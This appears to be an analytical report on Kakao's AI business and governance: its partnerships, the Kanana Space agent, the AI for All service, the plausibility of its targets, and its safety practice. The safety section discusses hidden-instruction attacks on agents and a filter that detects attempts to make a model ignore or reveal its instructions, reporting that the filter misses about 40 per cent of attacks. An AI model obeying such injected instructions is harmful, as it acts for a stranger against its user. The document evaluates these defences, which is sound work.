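Chung also reported that time in KakaoTalk rose by about four minutes a day, comparing the two months before and after people started using ChatGPT for Kakao or Kanana in KakaoTalk. This is better evidence than a comparison between users and non-users because it follows the same groups over time. But Kakao had redesigned KakaoTalk and added a short-video feed in late September 2025 (Kakao, 2025), which could account for some of the increase.

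On the same February call, Chung disclosed a partnership with Google, whose Android system runs many of the phones that Kanana in KakaoTalk has to work on. Kakao would work directly with Android's developers on AI that runs on the device, and cooperate on Google's planned AI glasses. It was also discussing a sizeable cloud contract for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Chung planned to spend less of Kakao's own money by working with Google on devices and with OpenAI on consumer services.

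The Kanana app did less well. It was separate from KakaoTalk and had two characters, Nana for individuals and Kana for groups, designed to remember conversations and remind people of plans. Chung had first promised a service for 2024, but Kakao didn't open a test version until May 2025, and it closed the app on 15 October 2026. Naver had closed two AI services that April. OpenAI's models were originally supposed to power the Kanana app, so the partnership now reaches users mainly through ChatGPT for Kakao.

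Kakao introduced the app's successor, Kanana Space, two days before the closure. Users open it from anywhere in KakaoTalk by swiping with two fingers, then type or speak. It can search old conversations and the web, sort unread messages, manage a calendar and change settings. In a demonstration, it picked out work messages, summarized them and drafted a reply. *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface* (Lee, 2026) reports that Kakao intends to add shopping, reservations and money transfers, with the user approving each payment or message. A closed test for people who signed up in advance began in December, and Chung plans to expand it in 2027.

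### Opening KakaoTalk to other companies' agents

An assistant that books and buys things for users needs access to other companies' services. In August 2025 Kakao opened PlayMCP, where developers can build and register tools for AI services to use. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. In February 2026 Chung said she expected at least three important partners to join by the end of June. On 6 August Kakao announced a partnership with Coupang Eats, a food-delivery service. The AI is supposed to recognize when people in a conversation want to order food, suggest dishes based on their past preferences, and take the order and payment inside KakaoTalk.

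Chung described Kakao's two technical routes on the third-quarter call on 5 November. One connects Kakao's agent directly to a partner's agent. The other uses an agent that operates a website or app through its screen, as a person would (박, 2026, *정신아 "카카오 AI 전략, 답변→실행으로…12월 '카나나 스페이스' 시범 운영*). Direct connections are more dependable, but each one requires an agreement like the one with Coupang Eats. Screen-operating agents can reach many more services, but the services' owners can block them.

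Pickle, an agent app from a Korean start-up in Silicon Valley, passed 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days and topped Apple's free-app chart in South Korea in late November. It already reserves restaurants, arranges transport and telephones customer-service centres, tasks that Kanana Space is only meant to do later. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* that some service providers had restricted AI agents because of concerns about identity checks, personal data and who is responsible for mistakes. Kakao has far more users than Pickle and existing relationships with merchants, which should make agreements easier to get.

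Kakao also plans to let people bring in their own agents. Kanvas, a tool for running a team of agents on a personal computer, entered internal testing in late October, and Kakao aimed to release it by the end of 2026. KakaoTalk is due to get a space in the first half of 2027 where users can access agents made by Kakao, its partners and themselves.

### AI for All

Kakao is also building an assistant for the science ministry's AI for All project, which is meant to give everyone in the country access to AI services built on domestic models. On 28 August 2026 the ministry chose teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six bidders. The three teams share 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year, and from 2027 the government will help pay to run the services, according to 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 카카오 "익숙한 메신저로 국민 AI 장벽 낮춘다…외부 에이전트 결합*.

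SK Telecom's service, A.ll, works by phone call and text message, and the company's existing AI service has more than 10 million monthly users. KT's EeumCube will be available on television and through partners' shopping and property sites. People will open Kakao's service, Dr. TalkTalk, in KakaoTalk and talk to a character named Boksimi. Kakao is also preparing a telephone version with the carrier LG Uplus.

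Kakao plans to build Dr. TalkTalk on two Kanana models and two EXAONE models from LG AI Research, with LG Uplus running the models and the chips. 정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스* reported this plan after interviewing Kim Se-woong, the Kakao vice-president in charge. The project requires domestic models for at least half of each service, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. Kakao is therefore about to offer a competitor to ChatGPT a few taps away from ChatGPT for Kakao. Yoo Yong-ha, who presented ChatGPT for Kakao at its launch, is also in charge of the new product.

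Kim described a service that would complete a task for the user, such as telling an elderly person about a benefit and then filing the application. But 최 and 윤 (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*, reported that the three teams would offer general chatbots at first and add specialized agents in 2027. Kakao has built the service as a web page separate from KakaoTalk so that other organizations, such as the government's online services portal, could put their own front end on it. It also wants a marketplace where start-ups can offer agents, with checks to stop them from taking personal data without permission, according to 김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*.

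On 2 December, the ministry announced that all three AI for All services would open on 15 December. The companies were still making final checks, according to *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026). The project had promised a free service without usage limits, but ZDNet Korea reported on 1 December that President Lee Jae-myung opposed providing it free and had proposed a "data dividend".

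Kakao's goal for Dr. TalkTalk is 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million in 2027. Kim said he based the first figure on how quickly the payments service KakaoPay had grown inside KakaoTalk, and that it was partly a statement of what the team had to achieve. A launch on 15 December leaves 17 days to reach the 2026 goal, which would require about 294,000 new users a day. ChatGPT for Kakao gained around 75,000 a day up to February. A prominent place in KakaoTalk could bring enough first visits to meet the goal, but January's figures will be a better guide to whether people find the service useful.

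### Do the user and revenue goals add up?

Kakao has set the following targets for its AI services and for KakaoAI.

| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 5 million monthly users of Dr. TalkTalk | End of 2026 |
| 10 million monthly users of AI in KakaoTalk | End of 2026 |
| 10 million monthly users of Dr. TalkTalk | End of 2027 |
| AI-related share of KakaoTalk business revenue in double digits | 2028 |
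| AI business breaks even | 2028 |
| 20 million daily AI users | 2030 |
| KakaoAI revenue of at least 6 trillion won, with a 30 per cent operating margin | 2030 |

In November Chung said that Kakao could "sufficiently" reach 10 million monthly AI users by the end of the year because active users were increasing. She has not said whether Dr. TalkTalk counts towards the 10 million. If it does, a service opening in mid-December could supply half of the total.

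The target for 2030 is much harder. Chung explained it at the August briefing on the split, according to 정 (2026), in *[일문일답] 카카오 "인적분할, 주주가치 제고 위한 결정⋯카카오X, 지주사 전환 계획 無*. About 30 million people actively chat in KakaoTalk, and Kanana in KakaoTalk has a "stickiness", the ratio of daily to monthly users, of 60 to 70 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 18 to 21 million daily users.

The calculation leaves out how many of the 30 million active chatters will use the AI at all. Chung's figure of 20 million daily users requires nearly all of them to use it each month. If stickiness, the share of monthly users who use the AI on a given day, is 70 per cent, Kakao needs 28.6 million monthly users, or 95 per cent of active chatters. At 60 per cent it needs 33.3 million, which is more than the total number of active chatters. If half of the active chatters used the AI each month and returned as often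 as the early users did, Kakao would have 9 to 10.5 million daily users.

They probably won't all be that keen, because late adopters tend to use a service less. If stickiness fell to 40 per cent, Kakao would need 50 million monthly users, or practically everyone on KakaoTalk. Chung does expect useful agents to get more people using KakaoTalk actively, and the app has nearly 20 million users beyond the 30 million she started from. She also cited the extra time AI users spend in the app, but longer visits don't add daily users. Even if Kakao reaches 10 million monthly users this year with the stickiness she cites, it will have 6 to 7 million daily users and will have to triple that number in four years.

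Kakao could meet its revenue goal mostly through advertising and shopping in KakaoTalk. Chung wants AI to bring in a double-digit share of KakaoTalk's business revenue by 2028, which implies that it brings in less than a tenth now. She would meet that target at 10 per cent, and most of the 6 trillion won would then have to come from advertising and shopping. Both may well keep growing without much help from an assistant. Kakao's platform business, which includes them, grew 17 per cent to 1.23 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026. Group operating profit rose 36 per cent to 277 billion won on revenue of 2.1 trillion, both quarterly records.

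The 30 per cent margin is the harder target, since it requires 1.8 trillion won in operating profit on revenue of 6 trillion won. The whole Kakao group made 732 billion won in 2025, a margin of 9 per cent, and KakaoAI is due to start with about 700 billion won a year before depreciation. Shin, the chief financial officer, expects AI losses to start shrinking only in 2027. If the AI business breaks even in 2028 as planned, KakaoAI will have only two more years to reach 30 per cent.

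Naver has some evidence that AI can make advertising more valuable. In its second-quarter results, it reported that advertisements in its AI search summaries cost 30 per cent more per click than ordinary search advertisements and led to purchases more than three times as often. But people who use a search engine are often already looking for something to buy, while most people open KakaoTalk to talk to someone. Chung sees search advertising in KakaoTalk as possible in the medium to long term, if people get used to searching there.

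Dr. TalkTalk could add millions of users without adding much revenue. The government will help pay for it from 2027, but Kakao will eventually need another source of funding. According to 최 and 윤, the problems the three companies have yet to solve include finding a business model that can survive after state support ends.

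## What Kakao says and does about AI safety and Korean regulation

Kanana Space is eventually meant to search old conversations and make payments. An assistant that does this could leak private information, give harmful advice or obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message. Kakao has been writing ethical rules for its algorithms since 2018, and in 2025 it released filters that check what people ask an AI and what it answers. Nearly all of this work is voluntary. South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect only in January 2026.

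### Ethics principles since 2018

Kakao published its algorithm ethics charter in January 2018 and describes it as the first from a Korean company. In it, Kakao promised to keep its algorithms from producing biased results and to stop anyone inside or outside the company from manipulating them. The current text, in Kakao's *AI Ethics*, has eight clauses. Kakao added three of them later: inclusion in 2019, the protection of children in 2020 and privacy in 2022, according to Kakao (2024).

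In March 2023 the group adopted a broader set of nine principles for AI, and in autumn 2024 it added a tenth, called user agency. Under this principle, Kakao committed to trying to keep people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose their autonomy or endanger their physical, mental or social safety. Kakao's *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), the group's annual report on technology ethics, attributes the addition to cases in which flawed AI and over-reliance on it together threatened people's lives.

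The principles are broad, and some have obvious gaps. Kakao promises to explain its AI only as far as this doesn't hurt its competitiveness. It gives no measure for its user agency principle, and Chung's habit of counting extra time in KakaoTalk as a success for the AI may conflict with that principle. Kakao can't apply it without some idea of when extra use stops being good for people, since more time is not in itself a sign of unhealthy dependence.

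### Who can stop a release

The group's first technology ethics committee, set up in July 2022, brought together eight Kakao companies to exchange information. In April 2024 Kakao replaced it with a subcommittee of the CA Council, which covered ten companies and could set policy for all of them. The subcommittee reduced an earlier 63-question self-assessment to a checklist of seven core items, covering stages from planning and data to operation. In November 2025 Kakao (2025) told a UN forum that its checklists included human rights criteria.

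Before a group company launches or updates an AI service, its technical lead fills in the checklist, its lawyers review it and its chief executive signs it. The company then sends the checklist to the subcommittee, which files it. The chief executive can therefore hold back a release by refusing to sign, but the procedure has no step that lets the subcommittee hold one back. Kakao acknowledges that completing the checklist does not rule out every risk.

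In October 2024, the parent company added the Kakao AI Safety Initiative, or Kakao ASI, for its own models and services. Staff are supposed to identify, assess and respond to risks repeatedly, from the first design to later updates. Kakao calls a risk technical if the AI causes it and ethical if a person does. Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI* reported that the system also covers negligence and honest mistakes. Kakao explains in its *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* that it assesses each kind of risk differently and then sets priorities, but it gives no severity scale and no level of risk that would rule out a release.

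Before a deployment, Kakao's AI Safety team assesses the risks with help from legal, privacy, security and public-relations staff. A company-wide risk committee reviews the results and decides which issues the executives need to settle. The executives then make the final decision. Only they can refuse a deployment, though the safety team can object to it.

The people who supervise AI ethics at Kakao have also built its products. In 2024 Lee Sang-ho led both the ethics subcommittee and Kanana X, which included the AI Safety team. By July 2026 Kim Se-woong chaired the subcommittee and was also in charge of Dr. TalkTalk. This has advantages, since product leaders know the services well and can change them early. But Kim is responsible for raising ethical concerns about AI while trying to win millions of users for his own service.

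KakaoBank separates the two jobs more clearly. Its IT audit team rates each AI model as high, medium or low risk. High- and medium-risk models have to pass a set of checks, and high-risk models also need approval from the bank's chief AI governance officer. If the split goes ahead, the bank and most of the consumer AI will be in different companies, and the CA Council will close. The group's ethics subcommittee would then need to move if it is still part of the council.

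### How Kanana Safeguard works

Kanana Safeguard is a set of three filter models that Kakao released in May 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Kakao (2025) said it was the first Korean company to release such filters openly. Kakao (2026) said it was using Kanana Safeguard in its key AI services by June 2026, but did not name the services.

| Filter | Parameters | What it checks | What it looks for |
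|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | 8 billion | The user's message and the AI's answer | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation |
| Kanana Safeguard-Siren | 8 billion | The user's message | Adult-only content, requests for professional advice, personal information, intellectual property |
| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | 2.1 billion | The user's message | Attempts to make the AI ignore or reveal its instructions |

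Kakao used separate models because the three jobs need different information. If someone asks how to steal from a friend, the first filter marks the message as unsafe, but if the AI refuses to help, it marks the exchange as safe. Siren checks only the question, since some questions are risky whatever the answer. Kakao's *AI's self-protection system* gives the example of asking whether to disinfect a cut with soju, a Korean spirit.

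Each filter is a language model that replies with a single token meaning either "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, identifying the category. This is much faster and cheaper to run than a model that writes out an explanation, which matters when a service receives thousands of requests at once. But the result comes without a probability, according to *Kanana Safeguard*, a documentation page from the software company Mozilla.ai, so a service can't easily make the filter a little stricter or more lenient.

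Kakao warns that "safe" means only that the text falls outside the listed categories. *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary by Featherless AI, which hosts the model, adds that the filter ignores earlier turns of a conversation. It can therefore miss a risk that becomes clear only over several messages.

The filter for attacks on the AI's instructions was hard to train because there was almost no Korean data. Kakao first asked a language model to translate foreign examples, but the examples were attacks on language models and disrupted the translation. Ordinary translation software avoided this problem but often lost the nuance that made a prompt an attack. Kakao then used a language model to find the examples whose meaning had changed, and translated them again or deleted them. Specialists also wrote more examples by hand.

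At launch, Kakao tuned this filter to avoid blocking innocent messages, even if that meant missing more attacks. It considered this acceptable because the first filter could still catch a harmful answer. It planned to adjust the balance in later updates.

### What Kakao and outsiders found in tests

The usual score for such filters is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. F1 is high only when both are high, and its maximum is 1.

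On Kakao's internal Korean test sets, its main filter scored 0.946 and Siren scored 0.926. On the Siren test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.862 and Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter scored 0.692, according to Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard-Siren*. Kakao wrote these tests around its own risk categories, which gives its filters an advantage.

Two Korean developers of rival filters have also tested Kakao's filters, and each ranked its own product first. In *SGuard-v1*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared them with a filter they had developed at Samsung SDS, an IT services company. MarkrAI's *ksafeguard-8b* presents a filter built on Kakao's open Kanana 1.5 model.

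| Filter | Test set | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | Kakao's internal Korean set | 0.946 |
| Kanana Safeguard | Samsung SDS's private Korean set | 0.896 |
| Kanana Safeguard | Three English tests translated into Korean | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Kanana Safeguard | Five English sets, average | 0.76 |
| Kanana Safeguard | Four English sets, run by Mozilla.ai | 0.73 to 0.86 |
| Kanana Safeguard-Siren | Kakao's internal Korean set | 0.926 |
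| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | Three Korean sets, average | 0.63 |
| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | Three English sets, average | 0.67 |

The best evidence for Kakao's filter is the Samsung SDS result in Korean, because a competitor had no reason to favour Kakao. Samsung's filter scored 0.900, close to Kakao's 0.896, and Meta's larger Llama Guard 4 scored 0.827. The gap was wider in English, where Samsung's filter averaged 0.83. MarkrAI's filter scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the translated tests, but it follows the labelling scheme of one of the English sets, which may have helped it.

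False alarms are the main filter's biggest weakness. Mozilla.ai tested it on two English sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and it wrongly flagged 49 per cent of one and 59 per cent of the other. Kakao trained the filter mainly for Korean, but MarkrAI found a similar problem in that language. Its test uses harmless Korean expressions such as "drug gimbap", a nickname for a rice roll that people find addictive. MarkrAI's own filter did best, wrongly flagging 12.4 per cent of the harmless prompts. An American filter came second at 31.4 per cent, so Kakao's filter, which was in the same comparison, must have flagged at least that many. All these tests are designed to cause false alarms, and everyday messages should cause far fewer.

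The filter for attacks did worse in tests by Lee and colleagues, missing an average of 40 per cent of attacks across three Korean test sets and 38 per cent across three English ones. It also flagged 5 per cent of a separate collection of ordinary Korean text and 1 per cent of a matching English collection.

Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would be high for a popular assistant. If one message in a thousand were an attack, then in a million messages the filter would catch about 600 of the 1,000 attacks and flag about 50,000 harmless messages. Only about one flag in 84 would be correct, so a service would do better to check flagged messages again than to block them immediately. Kakao was right to worry about false alarms, but at these rates it had not solved the problem by November 2025.

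Kakao also tests the safety of its language models. In August 2026 it reported that its two small Kanana-2 models both scored 0.70 on AssurAI, a Korean safety test with 9,560 items. Google's Gemma models of similar size scored 0.68 and 0.66, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.58 and 0.62. According to Asia Economy's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, Kakao developed the test with KAIST and the Telecommunications Technology Association, and another AI model graded the answers. The scores rank the models against one another, with no minimum required for release. Kakao published the scores three weeks after releasing the models, although its AI safety leader, Kim Kyung-hoon, described the exercise as an advance check.

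Kakao plans to run such tests routinely before public releases and to extend them to AI agents. That is overdue, because Kanana Space is already in testing. A text filter can flag a dangerous reply, but it won't detect that an agent is about to pay the wrong person. For now, the requirement that users approve each payment or message is probably a more important safeguard than the filters.

### Government bodies and the AI Basic Act

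In April 2024 Kakao became the first Korean member of the AI Alliance, an international group led by IBM and Meta, and joined its working group on trust and safety. At the AI Seoul Summit that May, Kakao and 13 other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Naver, announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge on safe AI. In November 2024 Kakao signed an agreement with South Korea's new AI Safety Institute to cooperate on research, testing and policy.

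Kakao also had a representative on the committee that prepared the institute, and it joined government working groups on AI ethics and copyright. In January 2025, the institute's director, Kim Myung-ju, planned to build a system for managing AI risks with Kakao, Naver and LG AI Research, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. This involvement gives Kakao practical experience to offer regulators and a chance to influence rules that will apply to it.

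The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Its formal title covers both the development of AI and a foundation for its reliability. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, an amendment passed on 31 December 2025 added a definition of training data and a legal basis for AI research institutes, and expanded the role of the national AI committee. Kakao had described its checklist as part of the group's self-regulation. Now that the Act is in force, Kakao's internal rules must comply with it.

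Kakao's most visible response came in July 2026, when it announced an outside advisory panel on AI ethics. Lee (2026), in *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*, reported that the company was responding to the enforcement of the Act and the spread of AI agents. The panel's seven members include specialists in ethics, law and children's rights. They will meet regularly, and Kakao has promised to use their advice in its internal policies and to make the panel's activities public. Kim Se-woong said the panel would bring "independent perspectives" into Kakao's policies.

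The panel's independence has limits. One member, Kim Myung-ju, heads the AI Safety Institute, which may have to assess Kakao's AI. Another, the ethics professor Byun Soon-yong, helped Kakao write its user agency principle. Their knowledge of the company is useful, but the panel advises on standards and has no say over individual releases. Its influence would be easier to judge if Kakao published the advice it rejects as well as the advice it takes.

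### Chung on privacy, domestic AI and larger risks

Chung's main public message about responsible AI is that AI should serve people. She calls her approach "Human-Centric AI", and in her New Year's address in January 2026 she described AI as a "creative multiplier" for individual ability. According to Kakao, she also said the company would develop its consumer services and core technology itself and improve on-device AI that protects privacy.

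Privacy is a good reason to run Kanana in KakaoTalk on the phone itself, but it applies to only part of what Kakao offers. ChatGPT for Kakao depends on OpenAI, and many requests to Kakao's own models will still go to servers. People who use several of these assistants in one app may find it hard to tell which of their words leave the phone.

In her October 2025 letter to shareholders, Chung pledged about 50 billion won over five years to train AI experts and support research and start-ups with South Korea's four science and technology institutes. The Korea Times (2025) reported this as one of three parts of her commitment to responsible management, along with raising shareholder value and supporting small businesses, and AI safety was not among them.

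Kakao's ten AI principles cover discrimination, privacy, malicious use and abnormal behaviour by AI systems, but they do not mention the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. Naver, Kakao's main domestic rival, says it takes this risk seriously (NAVER, 2024), and its safety framework has a separate category for misuse, including the development of biochemical weapons.

The omission is easier to defend for the fairly small models Kakao trains than for its plans for KakaoTalk. Once people can bring other developers' agents into the app, some may run on far more capable models than Kanana. Kakao will then have to decide what these agents may do there, and its published principles give little guidance on when to block one.
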